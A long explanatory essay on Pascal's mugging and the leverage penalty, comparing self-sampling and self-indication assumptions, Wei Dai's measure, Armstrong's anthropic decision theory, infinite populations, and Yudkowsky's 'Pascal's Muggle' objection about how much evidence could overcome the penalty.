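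In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Branwen complains that Baumann justifies his view only by calling the alternative implausible, and tries to give a better reason. The mugger could offer any of infinitely many amounts, and Branwen argues that if the same minimum probability applied to all of them, the probabilities would add up to something absurd. But Pascal's figure is the probability that the mugger pays *if* he names a particular amount, and there is no limit on what such probabilities can add up to. A coin, for example, has a one-half chance of landing heads whichever of infinitely many people tosses it. Branwen's argument would be correct for the probability that the mugger names a particular amount *and* pays it, since he can name only one.

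### The mugger's Boss

Hiller and Hasan tested a shrinking probability in their 2023 dialogue, before turning to the argument that rival muggers cancel each other out. Their Pascal refuses to name a single probability in advance, but agrees to name a formula. The probability that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss is

1 ÷ (10^6 × (x + 1,000)).

For one day, this probability is about one in a billion. However many days the mugger promises, the expected bliss is less than a millionth of a day, or under a tenth of a second. Pascal also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x, and calculates that the offer isn't worth his wallet.

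The mugger then introduces his Boss. She has arranged for 2^x others to silently promise Pascal the same number of days that the mugger was going to promise. The 2^x cancels the 1/2^x in Pascal's calculation. Every large value of x now contributes about a millionth of a day, and there are infinitely many values, so the total is infinite. Pascal thinks the story about the Boss has a probability of one in 1,000 quadrillion, but multiplying an infinite total by that probability still gives an infinite result.

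Pascal tries a steeper formula with 2^x in place of x, which makes the total tiny again. The mugger calls this ad hoc, since Pascal's only reason for changing the formula is that he doesn't want to pay. The mugger also objects that the Boss can always turn out to have greater powers. Pascal concedes that he has no independent reason to prefer one formula to another. He also can't justify refusing to give a formula, because he gives probabilities for other things.

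The Boss defeats the reciprocal formula because Pascal applies it to each mugger separately, although together they are promising x × 2^x days. If he applied it to the total instead, the combined offer would be worth less than a millionth of a day for every x, and so would the average over all x. Pascal has no particular reason to use the total, because his formula is based only on a feeling that larger promises are less credible. The leverage penalty does provide a reason, at least when the beneficiaries are other people. The penalty depends on the number of people whose fates your decision determines, which is the same whether one Matrix lord promises to save them all or many lords each promise to save some.

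### Two thousand pennies or twenty dollars

Branwen's notes also offer a defence of 1/N that needs no account of who you might have been. A prior can shrink more slowly than the reward grows, at the same rate, or faster. If it shrinks more slowly, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to get the money. This part of the argument is sound, because a probability of 1/N^0.99 leaves an expected N^0.01 lives at stake, which grows without limit as N increases.

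Either of the other rates would stop the mugger from succeeding just by raising his number, but Branwen thinks a prior that shrinks faster than 1/N has a different defect. Suppose the mugger asks for a penny instead of $20 and says he will ask another 1,999 times. Each penny buys a much smaller promise, which the agent finds much more credible. The agent could therefore accept all 2,000 penny deals but refuse the $20 deal, even though the total payment and total promise are the same. Branwen says an agent with a 1/N prior would treat the two offers alike.

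It would not if the probability depends on the size of the promise. Suppose the mugger promises $1,000 for every dollar he receives, so $10 for a penny or $20,000 for $20. The table gives the expected payment for three priors, where R is the promised amount in dollars.

| Probability that he pays | Penny deal | $20 deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/R | $1, so accept | $1, so refuse |
| 1/R^2 | 10 cents, so accept | 0.005 cents, so refuse |
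| 1 in 10,000, whatever he promises | 0.1 cents, so refuse | $2, so refuse |

With a 1/R prior, every promise has an expected value of one dollar, so the agent will pay a penny for it but not $20. Branwen attributes this switch to priors steeper than 1/R, but it happens here too. Only a fixed probability makes the agent treat the two deals alike at every rate of return, and a mugger can exploit that agent by promising more.

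Branwen may have meant something else, since he writes that an agent whose constant is 0.9 will accept no muggings, while one whose constant is 1.1 will accept them all. That makes sense if the constant is the expected return on each dollar paid, so that the probability depends on how much the mugger promises *per dollar*. The mugger promises $1,000 per dollar in both deals, so the agent finds them equally credible and treats them alike. But it would also do so if the probability shrank with the square of the promise per dollar. An agent might instead add up all 2,000 promises first, which seems sensible when the mugger has announced his plan and will either keep his word or not. Splitting the deal then makes no difference, however steeply the probability falls. The argument doesn't single out 1/N on any reading.

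Branwen adds that a 1/N agent learns from its losses, because each broken promise lowers the constant until the agent stops paying. An agent with a steeper prior can also learn this way. Branwen replies that the mugger could come back with even smaller offers, but under a 1/R prior those offers are also better value per penny.

He was still looking for a reason to choose 1/N in particular, and suggested that the compactness of 3↑↑↑↑3 is an accident of our notation. Other languages would need a very long string to express it, and he guessed that its average description length across all languages would be about 3↑↑↑↑3. The usual reply is that a program in any other language can begin with an interpreter for ours, which adds only a fixed length. Even if the guess were right, it would not support 1/N, because under the complexity penalty a description N bits long gives a prior of 1/2^N, one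 of the steep priors that Branwen had rejected.

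## Which theory of self-location the penalty needs

None of the arguments that avoid the question of who you might have been produces a penalty of 1/N, so the leverage penalty depends on the claim that you could have been one of the mugger's victims. The mugger can attack that claim directly. In the 2007 thread, Wei Dai asked what would follow if the mugger added that nobody else has such powers and that the universe contains only one copy of you. Another participant in *Pascal's Mugging* had the mugger promise that his victims will all know they are powerless, which also implies that you can't be one of them.

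The penalty works only if you count yourself as a possible victim before you take your own experience into account. If you leave the victims out from the start, then the only person left in the world where the mugger's story is true is the one who gets a genuine offer. Your experience fits that person perfectly, so the story is no less probable for having N victims in it. The victims therefore have to count even though you know you are not one of them, just as the losing tickets in a lottery still count after you have looked at your own.

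The participant who raised the objection noted that anyone who amended Solomonoff induction in this way would have to do it so that "it accepted Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument".

### The doomsday argument

An argument by the physicist Brandon Carter concerns how long humanity will last. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose ordinary evidence makes it equally probable that humanity will die out after 200 billion births or after 200 trillion. If you reason as a random member of everyone who will ever live, your chance of having your exact place in the order of births is one in 200 billion in the short future and one in 200 trillion in the long one. Your place is a thousand times more likely if humanity dies out early, so the probability of an early end rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent.

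The leverage penalty and the doomsday argument both count people you know you are not as people you might have been. For the penalty, these are the people in the mugger's simulation, and for the doomsday argument, they are people born in the distant future. On both arguments, a world with so many of these people is probably not the actual one. Anyone who accepts the penalty but rejects the doomsday argument has to explain why you could have been a simulated victim in another universe but not a human born in the year 5000, and a good explanation is hard to think of. Many people find the doomsday argument absurd because your date of birth seems to have no bearing on asteroids or wars, so for them this connection is a serious objection to the penalty.

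Both arguments rely on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), and its main rival, the self-indication assumption (SIA), blocks the doomsday argument. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) compares the two assumptions using an example from Bostrom. If a fair coin lands heads, one person is created, in room 1. If it lands tails, two identical people are created, in rooms 1 and 2. You wake up in one of these rooms.

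Under SSA, you give each possible world its ordinary probability and then assume that you are a random member of the observers in it. The probability of heads stays at 1/2. Under SIA, you assume that you are a random member of all the observers who might exist. You could be in any of three positions, each with probability 1/3, and only one of them exists if the coin lands heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

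Now you learn that you are in room 1. Under SSA, the probability of heads rises to 2/3, because you were certain to be in room 1 if the coin landed heads and had only an even chance of it otherwise. This is a small version of the doomsday argument. Under SIA, the probability of heads rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the usual probability for a fair coin. The same happens with the future of humanity. The long future contains a thousand times as many people, so under SIA your existence makes it a thousand times more probable, and your early birth then cancels that increase. Armstrong credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with this reply to Carter.

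### One threat under both assumptions

The same cancellation removes the leverage penalty. You have just met a man who says he is a Matrix lord, and you could be in either of two worlds. The ordinary world has M people, m of whom meet a man who falsely claims to be a Matrix lord. The Matrix-lord world has N people, exactly one of whom, the lever-holder, meets a real Matrix lord and decides what happens to the rest. The Matrix-lord world has prior odds of p against the ordinary one, before you consider who you are.

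Under SSA, you had a chance of m/M of meeting such a man if you live in the ordinary world, and a chance of 1/N if you live in the Matrix-lord world. The posterior odds that you are the lever-holder are therefore

p × (1/N) ÷ (m/M) = pM/(mN).

If you are, about N lives depend on you, so the expected stake is pM/m. It doesn't depend on N.

Under SIA, you also multiply the prior odds by N/M, because the Matrix-lord world has N/M times as many people you might have been. The posterior odds are then p/m, so the expected stake, pN/m, grows in proportion to N.

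Suppose that the ordinary world has ten billion people, that ten of them meet a false Matrix lord, and that p is 10^−15.

| People in the Matrix-lord world (N) | Odds that you are the lever-holder, SSA | Expected lives at stake, SSA | Odds that you are the lever-holder, SIA | Expected lives at stake, SIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^30 | 10^−36 | 10^−6 | 10^−16 | 10^14 |
| 10^100 | 10^−106 | 10^−6 | 10^−16 | 10^84 |
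| 3↑↑↑3 | 10^−6 ÷ 3↑↑↑3 | 10^−6 | 10^−16 | 3↑↑↑3 ÷ 10^16 |

At $5,000 a life, the stake under SSA is worth half a cent. Under SIA, with N at 10^30, the stake is a hundred trillion lives, which implies that you should hand over everything you own.

SIA gives no protection, even though it also has you reason as a random person. Before the man speaks to you, SIA makes it very improbable that you are the lever-holder. With N at 10^30, it makes you 100,000 times more likely to live in the Matrix-lord world than in the ordinary one, but almost certainly as a victim. When you find yourself in the alley, you learn that you are not a victim, and the odds on the Matrix-lord world fall sharply, but only to p/m because they started so high. Under SSA they started at p, and the same discovery reduces them to almost nothing.

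The calculation treats odds and probabilities as the same, which makes little difference while p is small. It also leaves false Matrix lords out of the Matrix-lord world, but adding them at the ordinary rate of one encounter per billion people hardly changes the result under SSA. A more important simplification is putting everyone in the reference class, the group you treat yourself as a random member of under SSA. If the reference class contains only people who have met a self-proclaimed Matrix lord, all of its members in both worlds have had your experience. The experience is then no evidence about which world you are in, so the odds are p and the stake is pN, even larger than under SIA. The penalty therefore needs SSA with a reference class wide enough to include the victims, whatever they know about themselves. Armstrong lists the choice of reference class among SSA's standing problems,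 since its boundaries can seem arbitrary and moving them changes the probabilities.

### What SIA can and cannot recover

Someone who prefers SIA might try to restore the penalty by adding more worlds to the comparison. The ordinary world above has ten billion people whatever number the mugger names, but a universe can be large without a Matrix lord. Suppose a third world has N people, no Matrix lord, and the usual one person in a billion meeting a fraud, and that its prior odds against the small ordinary world are one in a hundred. If N is 10^30, this world contains 10^21 people in your position. Weighting them by the prior odds, as SIA does, gives 10^19, against 10^−15 for the lever-holder. Your odds of being the lever-holder drop to 10^−34, and the expected stake is a ten-thousandth of a life, or 50 cents.

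N cancels here too, because the number of deceived people in the third world grows as fast as the number of victims in the mugger's story. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts false encounters in the same way, but within one world instead of across possible worlds. Large ordinary universes are simpler than equally large universes with a Matrix lord, so it seems reasonable to give the ordinary ones a much higher prior. The repair works for any single N the mugger might name.

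SIA runs into difficulty because you have to consider every N at once. Under SIA, a story gains credence in proportion to the number of people it puts in your position, and that number can grow much faster than the complexity penalty, just as payoffs can. One such story is that a hidden realm contains 3↑↑↑3 people whose experiences are exactly like yours. A few lines of code would specify that number, so under SIA this hypothesis gets far more credence than every ordinary one, and a hypothesis with 3↑↑↑↑3 such people gets far more still. A defender of SIA can reply that expected value has the same trouble with large numbers and nobody gives it up for that reason. That may be a fair defence of SIA, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped to use SIA against the mugger.

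Bostrom's objection to SIA, the Presumptuous Philosopher, concerns the same feature. Physicists are about to test whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the larger universe a trillion trillion times more probable. Armstrong notes that this argument works only if the larger universe also contains more philosophers in the same position. If each universe contains exactly one, SIA still favours the larger universe by a factor of a trillion trillion, but the chance that any given observer is the philosopher is smaller there by the same factor. These factors cancel, so the two universes are equally probable. The two-world mugging has this form because there is only one lever-holder, however large N becomes.

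So SSA supports the penalty but also the doomsday argument. SIA avoids the doomsday argument, but it leaves you exposed to the mugger or, once you include all the large worlds, without definite probabilities. There may be other options, since *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* shows that SIA and a version of SSA that samples moments of observers' lives are both special cases of a more general principle.

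### Wei Dai's single measure

In 2007, Wei Dai tried to get the benefit of the penalty in another way, by proposing that people be given less weight the more information it takes to locate them. This weight, or measure, would determine both how likely you are to be a given person and how much that person matters.

Yudkowsky asked where this "mysterious" measure comes from, and why it would be right to care about people in proportion to it. Dai answered with an analogy from quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement splits the universe into branches with unequal weights, and someone who accepts it presumably cares more about people in the heavier branch. If that is reasonable, weighting people unequally is not absurd in itself. Dai didn't claim to know why it is reasonable. He also argued that some discount is unavoidable, because expected utilities don't converge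 if everyone counts equally.

Yudkowsky's other objections concerned location. It takes more information to say where he is as the universe expands, so he asked whether the value of his existence was steadily shrinking. Dai said it was, but that everyone else's was shrinking by the same factor, so no choice between two actions would change. This answer is good because only relative weights matter to a decision. Yudkowsky's giant arrow in orbit is a harder case because it would change relative weights, and Dai called it the more serious problem.

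The arrow also shows why the measure, if you use it only for beliefs, cannot replace the leverage penalty. In the Matrix-lord world, "the one person whose decision counts" is a short description that picks out the lever-holder as an arrow would, while picking out one particular victim among N takes much more information. The lever-holder's measure could therefore be far greater than 1/N of the total. Dai's scheme stops the mugger by limiting how much the victims *matter*, and someone who thinks that each of them matters as much as anyone else will not accept that limit.

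Bostrom, also in the thread, was willing to use the weight of a quantum branch for both anthropic probabilities and moral importance. But he saw a problem with extending the idea to a simple universe with two very similar observers. Because he rejected SIA, he would give each observer a probability of 1/2 of being you, but a moral weight of 1. He asked whether Dai was assuming SIA, or perhaps defending average utilitarianism, which values a population's average welfare rather than its total.

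Dai replied that his proposal did require SIA, but in a restricted form. If one universe has one observer and another has two, and all three observers are equally hard to specify, the universe with two gets a probability of 2/3. But having infinitely many observers cannot raise a universe's probability without limit, because their measures cannot add up to more than the universe's own measure. Dai thought this kept the Presumptuous Philosopher problem under control. He used the same measure for probability and for how much each person matters because he thought people who didn't know who they were going to be would want each person to matter in proportion to the chance of being that person.

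He also warned against applying the measure twice. Suppose that two universes have one observer each, and the second observer has twice the measure of the first. You are one of them, and you win a prize if you guess which. "Second" is twice as good a guess as "first". You would get four times as good if you counted the measure twice, by reasoning that you are twice as likely to be in the second universe and also that a prize there matters twice as much. In the mugging, the corresponding mistake would be to divide both the victims' importance and your chance of being the lever-holder by N. The expected stake would then shrink as the number of people rose, and a genuine chance to save a billion people would be worth less than a genuine chance to save a thousand.

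To avoid this confusion, Dai recommended asking what you would want everyone with your perceptions and memories to do, wherever they are in reality, instead of asking which universe you are probably in.

### Choosing a policy instead of a probability

Armstrong develops a similar idea in detail in his anthropic decision theory, which uses only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, with no adjustment for who you are. Under this theory, people in identical positions treat their decisions as linked, since they will all decide alike, and make the decision with the best expected result. It is one of the "updateless" approaches, in which you follow the policy you would have chosen before learning your own situation.

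The result depends on what you value. Suppose everyone who wakes up in the two-room example is offered a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, should want people to buy it at any price below 67 pence, as a follower of SIA would, because there are two buyers if it pays and only one if it doesn't. An average utilitarian who counts only the people in the rooms should want them to buy it below 50 pence, as a follower of SSA would, because a second winner doesn't raise the average.

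Under Armstrong's rule, total and average utilitarians should also answer the mugger differently. Suppose the policy is that everyone who meets a self-proclaimed Matrix lord pays five dollars, which would otherwise save a thousandth of a life. In the ordinary world above, ten people pay and a hundredth of a life is lost. In the Matrix-lord world, which has a probability of about 10^−15, one person pays and N people live. A total utilitarian should adopt the policy if 10^−15 × N is more than a hundredth, that is, if the mugger threatens more than ten trillion people. For an average utilitarian, the loss is a hundredth of a life spread over ten billion people, or 10^−12 lives per person. The expected gain is at most 10^−15 lives per person, because saving everybody can't raise the average by more than one life each, so an average utilitarian should refuse however large N is.

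These are the same thresholds that SIA and SSA gave, but they don't require anyone to doubt the mugger in proportion to N. The average utilitarian refuses because of their values. Armstrong makes a similar point about the doomsday argument. He offers an average utilitarian a choice between two coupons that are equally likely to pay £1. One pays if humanity survives and becomes numerous, and the other depends on an unrelated event. The average utilitarian prefers the unrelated coupon, because a pound raises the average less in a large population. Armstrong calls this apparent fear of doom a quirk of average utilitarian preferences.

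This is a problem for the leverage penalty, because the mugging troubled people who add up lives. A total utilitarian who adopts SSA to escape the mugging will break a policy she would have endorsed beforehand. Before learning who she was, she would have wanted anyone in the alley to pay if more than ten trillion lives were threatened, but once she is there she refuses however many are threatened. Under SIA, she follows the policy and pays. Armstrong accepts the parallel consequence for the Presumptuous Philosopher, that a philosopher who is a total utilitarian should bet on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong finds this no stranger than maximising expected utility when the utilities are vast and the probabilities tiny, but doing that is exactly what seemed wrong with paying the mugger.

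*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether some theory of self-location would lead a person who considers only the causal effects of her choice to follow the policy that was best beforehand. In its general form, such a theory can assign probabilities to future actions as well as to her situation, but these probabilities must not depend on what she values. This seems the right requirement for beliefs, and it means that a defender of the penalty can't recommend SSA to total utilitarians merely because SIA would have them pay.

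An updateless total utilitarian who wants to refuse to pay the five dollars needs another reason, such as a limit on how much any outcome can matter. Someone who keeps the leverage penalty has to hold, as a basic principle, that you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist, even though this will sometimes conflict with the best policy.

### Infinitely many people

All of these calculations compare finite populations. Branwen objects in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* that if there are infinitely many people, each could affect any number of others. A penalty that relies on most people being powerless would then depend on cosmology, and he thinks a theory of rationality should not depend on what cosmologists currently believe.

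The penalty fails in an infinite world because "one person in N" no longer has a definite meaning. Suppose there are infinitely many lever-holders, each with a thousand victims. If you list each lever-holder followed by her victims, about one name in every thousand belongs to a lever-holder. But you can also list the same people by alternating lever-holders and victims, since neither group runs out, and then half of the names belong to lever-holders. Reordering the list doesn't change anyone's power, and the argument for the penalty gives no basis for choosing between the two orders.

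People who share one physical space have a fairly natural order. You can draw a sphere, count the people inside it, and see whether the share who are lever-holders approaches a fixed value as the sphere grows. That works if lever-holders are spread evenly, but a participant in the 2007 thread gave an example where it doesn't, in which people are spaced along an endless line, with everyone to the right of a certain point well off and everyone to the left badly off. Half of them are well off if you count equally far in both directions, but two thirds are if you always count twice as far to the right. The mugger's victims raise a further problem, since people in separate simulations needn't be at any particular distance from one another or from you.

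SIA breaks down even earlier. As Armstrong points out, it fails as soon as the *expected* number of observers is infinite, which can happen even when every possible world is finite. It happens under a complexity prior. A world of 3↑↑↑3 people has a prior of perhaps one over 2 to the power of a few thousand, and multiplying that by 3↑↑↑3 still gives practically 3↑↑↑3. Worlds with larger populations contribute even more, so the sum is infinite and you can't turn the weights into probabilities.

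Armstrong says that his own theory still works with infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded or there are only finitely many options. The mugger offers only two options, paying and refusing, but that can't be enough for a total utilitarian whose expected totals are infinite or undefined for both. Bounded utility would be enough, though it would also limit what the mugger can threaten.

Dai's measure gives an infinite population a finite total weight, and Yudkowsky later considered dividing a universe's weight among its parts in a similar way. Some people must then count for more than others, because equal weights would add up to infinity if they were positive, however small, and to zero if they were zero. In Dai's scheme, people who are easier to locate, such as someone with a giant arrow pointing at them, count for more.

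## 2013: The objection that no evidence could ever overcome the penalty

Even in a finite world, where the head count gives a definite answer, the leverage penalty may be too strong. Evidence should be able to overcome a prior, but if your prior probability of being able to save a googolplex of people is one over a googolplex, you might never receive enough evidence to do so. Yudkowsky raised this objection in May 2013 in *Pascal's Muggle*, where he credited the reasoning behind the penalty to Hanson. A Pascal's Muggle, named after the people without magic in the Harry Potter novels, is an agent whose prior is so low that no possible evidence can persuade it that it can have a large impact.

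### The torn sky

In the essay's first dialogue, the stranger asks for five dollars and offers to do a googolplex people's worth of good. The agent puts the chance of that at about one in a googolplex and declines. The stranger's ragged clothes then become black robes with tiny galaxies in their folds, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. Through it the agent sees an image of the stranger at a keyboard, with a green button to press. People in the next street are screaming, so they seem to see it too.

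The agent still refuses. The stranger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it, or to explain the physics of his own universe and let the agent explore the program that contains the googolplex people. The agent answers that none of this would help. By now he is willing to believe that the stranger is a Matrix lord, but he remains absolutely certain that his five dollars will not save a googolplex lives. The stranger shrugs and vanishes, and the sky closes. (Whether the agent should have paid anyway is a separate question, since a tiny probability of a vast benefit might still be worth five dollars.)

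The only thing the agent can't believe is the size of his own influence. Suppose the stranger had offered to save a thousand people by pressing the same button. The limit of 100/N would then have allowed a prior as high as one in ten, and a hole in the sky would have been more than enough evidence to convince the agent. So he would believe that the button could save a thousand people but not a googolplex, although nothing he has seen suggests that saving the larger number is any harder for a Matrix lord.

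### Physics that would give us too much influence

A few days later, the agent is at work in a physics institute when a colleague brings him an explanation of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Her equations are simple and fit petabytes of telescope data exactly. He is excited until he realizes that, if she is right, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people. Humanity could destroy itself first, so the people now on Earth would have influence over whether those googolplex people ever exist. He assigns that much influence a prior probability of about one over a googolplex and concludes that her equations must be wrong.

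She tries to rescue the theory by suggesting that her own actions might have no net effect on whether those people come to exist. Her effects would have to cancel out to about the googolth decimal place. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so the agent estimates that each has at least a ten-trillionth of the influence over the future. A ten-trillionth of a googolplex is 10^(10^100 − 13), which is still practically a googolplex.

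This case is harder for a defender of the penalty than the case of the torn sky. As one commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* noted, it is easy to find reasons to distrust a superhuman stranger, who may be lying or may enjoy toying with people, and then stop thinking about the problem. Those reasons don't apply to equations, and the colleague has the same kind of evidence that physicists have for every theory they accept.

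The objection is that the penalty makes the agent's beliefs about ordinary physics depend on how many people that physics would let us affect. Suppose two theories are equally simple and fit every observation equally well, but only one would let our descendants run computers on dark energy. The penalty favours the theory that wouldn't by about a googolplex to one. If the colleague built a small dark-energy computer and it worked, the agent would have to expect the design to fail at some larger scale, for no physical reason.

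Yudkowsky insisted in 2007 that the number of people an atomic bomb would kill has no bearing on whether it ignites the atmosphere. The leverage penalty was meant to respect this, because it treats positions of power as improbable whether the power is used for good or harm. But the agent now decides a question in physics by how much power the answer would give him. Like the Presumptuous Philosopher, he tells physicists which theory of the universe's size is right, though he rejects the larger universe rather than the smaller one.

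Another commenter objected that nobody judges physical theories this way. Archimedes' law of buoyancy helped people build ships, which have affected billions of lives, and this was never a reason to doubt the law. Yudkowsky replied that a factor of 10^10 is insignificant compared with the evidence from seeing something float in a bathtub. This is a good answer for Archimedes, because about 33 bits of evidence are enough to offset a factor of 10^10. The objection is strong only if the number of lives is too large for any evidence to overcome the penalty.

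### The most that a lifetime of evidence can do

To overcome a prior of one over a googolplex, you need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about a googolplex to one, or 3.3 × 10^100 bits. The agent in the dialogue estimates that his eyes send his brain about a hundred megabits a second, and that early processing reduces this to about one megabit. A century is about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so at one megabit a second he would take in 3.2 × 10^15 bits of data.

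Suppose each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong. However confidently a hypothesis predicts that a bit will be a 1, every rival hypothesis must also give a 1 a probability of at least one in a trillion. No single bit can then favour a hypothesis by more than a trillion to one, and the largest possible likelihood ratio for the whole century is

(10^12)^(3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 10^(4 × 10^16).

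Yudkowsky's own bound, on the same assumptions, is a much looser 10^(10^26). The difference hardly matters, because you would need to live for more than 10^83 centuries to reach a googolplex to one at the first rate, and for 10^74 at the second.

Both figures are far too generous, because they treat every error as independent. A dream or a psychotic episode can corrupt everything you see at once. If one person in a trillion will at some time hallucinate a torn sky, including screaming neighbours and observatory reports, then seeing all this can't favour a Matrix lord over a hallucination by more than a trillion to one, however long it lasts.

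A commenter objected that Yudkowsky was equating bits of data with bits of evidence. One bit of data can carry any amount of evidence if you were sure enough beforehand that you would never see it. The agent could assign a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3 to seeing the torn sky, and then seeing it would be enough evidence to overcome the penalty. Probability theory allows this, but the agent would have to be practically certain that he would never hallucinate a torn sky, and nobody has grounds to trust their own eyes that much.

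Someone else argued that the torn sky rules out every ordinary explanation, so the Matrix lord's story can become the most probable one left despite its tiny prior. Improbable stories usually become credible this way, but here some alternatives remain. Even if hallucination had a prior probability of one in 10^1000, it would still be practically a googolplex times more probable than the power to save a googolplex people.

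Another complaint was that if no lifetime of evidence can overcome a probability that low, no lifetime of evidence could have justified it either. A defender can answer that the figure comes from counting, just as you can know that one ticket in a billion wins a lottery without watching a billion draws. But you do need to know that the draw is fair, and 1/N likewise depends on the disputed claim that you might have been any of the N people. If you allow even a one-in-a-trillion chance that this claim is mistaken, your probability of having the power is far higher than one over a googolplex. Evidence could then change your mind, but you would also be vulnerable to the mugger again, because a trillionth of a googolplex is still practically a googolplex.

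### Influence over 10^80 lives

None of this prevents you from believing in any influence that would fit inside the visible universe. Yudkowsky supposes, very roughly, that a successful civilisation could turn the 10^80 atoms within our reach into 10^80 centuries of life. About 10^11 humans have lived so far, for no more than a century or so each. If they are responsible for all of those future lives, up to 10^11 deciders share in each fate, on up to 10 occasions. By the same count of links as before, a random person's chance of being one of the deciders is at most

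10 × 10^11 ÷ 10^80 = 10^−68.

That is about 226 bits, less than the data in 29 characters of plain text. To overcome the penalty, your experiences have to be 10^68 times more probable if you are one of these early humans than if you are someone else. Yudkowsky thinks they easily are, if you take the situation at face value. Only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on the original Earth. Everyone else would see something different when they looked around, so looking around your own room should convince you at once.

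Being important by Earthly standards adds little to this. Suppose that ten thousand people in all of history make a major contribution to a project that saves humanity from extinction, and that you seem to be one of them. That is one human in ten million, or 23 more bits. Nearly all of the improbability comes from being an early human, which everyone on Earth already believes they are.

The same reply works against an objection about global warming in Branwen's *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. If humanity lasts for centuries or millennia, a solution to global warming would affect billions or trillions of people. Branwen argues that, with a prior of 1/N, we should start out believing that humanity has about a one in hundreds of billions or trillions chance of being able to do anything about it, which seems unduly pessimistic.

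Overcoming a prior of one in a trillion takes only 40 bits of evidence, and Branwen is comparing that prior with the opinion of someone who already has evidence about the date and about what people are doing to the climate. Before any evidence, a random human probably doesn't live at the time when people are warming the planet, but a newspaper is enough to show you that you do. The figure of one in a trillion also treats humanity as a single decision-maker. If eight billion people share the responsibility for a trillion future lives, the limit is 10 × 8 billion ÷ 1 trillion, or 8 percent.

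The table shows how much evidence would bring each claim to about even odds. By the calculation above, a century of perception can supply at most 1.3 × 10^17 bits.

| People with the influence | Lives affected | Highest prior | Bits needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight billion people alive today | 10^12 | 8 percent | 3.5 |
| Ten heads of government | 10^12 | 10^−10 | 33 |
| The first 10^11 humans | 10^80 | 10^−68 | 226 |
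| Ten people who deal with a Matrix lord | A googolplex | About one in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 |

### Experiences as rare as the influence

Yudkowsky turns this into a general requirement of coherence. The penalty allows you to believe that you have a large influence, but if you believe you hold a position that only one person in N could hold, your picture of the universe must imply that your experiences are at least that rare. Otherwise, most people with those experiences don't hold the position, and you probably don't either.

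One commenter illustrated this with a lottery. Catherine lives on a planet of 10^30 people and has won its lottery. Someone dressed as an official comes to ask for her identity card, but some pranksters dress up as officials and run away with people's cards. If pranksters visit one person in a billion, there are 10^21 pranksters and one real official, so Catherine should keep her card. She could safely hand it over if the visitor knew a secret code that a prankster would guess only once in 10^30 attempts. A 100-bit code is long enough and would fit on a lottery ticket.

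On a planet of 3↑↑↑3 people, no code she could read in her lifetime would be long enough, and vast numbers of other people would dream or hallucinate that their visitor had given the right answer. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of anyone who seems able to help 3↑↑↑3 people. A universe that large should contain many Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from the random motion of particles, complete with false memories. Even if only one being in 10^(10^50) had your exact experiences by accident, a googolplex of beings would still include 10^(10^100 − 10^50) of them, which is practically a googolplex. Almost everyone who ever believes they can help so many people is therefore hallucinating, and a prior that no experience can overcome seems appropriate.

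This gives the agent in the physics institute a slightly better reply. He could accept his colleague's equations and instead doubt that he is on the early Earth, since a universe with room for a googolplex people also has room for a great many simulated or accidental physicists. He would no longer have to dispute the telescope data. But if he is a simulated or accidental physicist, the telescopes probably aren't real either, and he loses his evidence for the equations.

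When the stakes are only 10^80 lives, deliberate copies of you matter more than accidental ones. Our descendants might run detailed simulations of their own past, called ancestor simulations. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky considers whether your experience of looking around the room happens in 10^20 ancestor simulations for every time it happens in reality. He says the penalty doesn't require this belief. In a comment elsewhere, though, he concluded that once you have moderately good evidence that a project could affect the whole future, the penalty makes an ancestor simulation the most likely explanation. The project may be as sound as it looks, but most copies of you are simulated, so their average influence is much smaller.

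The comment seems closer to what the penalty implies. Looking around the room gives you no evidence against a simulation in which the room looks the same. With 10^20 simulations, 10^31 of the 10^80 centuries of life would resemble yours, compared with 10^11 if nobody runs any. Under the self-sampling assumption, this makes your experiences 10^20 times more probable in a universe with the simulations. To keep believing that you are real, you would need to start with odds of more than 10^20 to one that nobody runs them. With the simulations, you still wouldn't be unimportant, since each early human's share of the future would average 10^49 centuries of life, down from 10^69.

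Another commenter described a world that seems to meet the coherence requirement however large the stakes. It is too small to contain many Boltzmann brains, but people in it can build a hypercomputer, a machine with unlimited computing power, and use it to simulate any number of happy lives. Everyone in the simulation sees a floating label identifying it as a simulation. You see no label, so your experiences are as rare as influence over all those people would be.

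Yudkowsky at first accepted this, replying that the missing label is evidence with a vast likelihood ratio, so a vast update is reasonable. The commenter then pointed out that almost any action would have a cosmically large expected payoff, because there is always some probability that the world is like this. Yudkowsky agreed that this sounded like a problem and said he hadn't considered it.

The problem arises from counting the missing label as evidence only once. The label's absence shows that you are not one of the simulated people, if they exist. It is also evidence that they don't exist, because nearly everyone in a world with the hypercomputer would see a label, and nobody would in a world without it. Under the self-sampling assumption, these two effects cancel and the penalty remains. Yudkowsky suggested something similar, but noticed that it would seem to bring back the doomsday argument.

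The self-sampling assumption weakens his reply about the 10^80 lives. Looking around the room shows that you are an early human, but you would see the same room if humanity were about to die out. Under the assumption, you are about 10^69 times less likely to be this early in a history with 10^80 centuries of life than in one that ends now, and nothing in the room offsets that. The same difficulty came up in later debates about how special our century is. The climate is a much easier case, because a future of a trillion people makes your early birth only about 11 times less likely.

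A defender can avoid the shift by counting causal nodes instead of people, since the visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms whether or not humanity survives. The 226 bits then have the effect Yudkowsky wanted. But counting nodes, taken literally, also makes it less probable that the visible universe exists.

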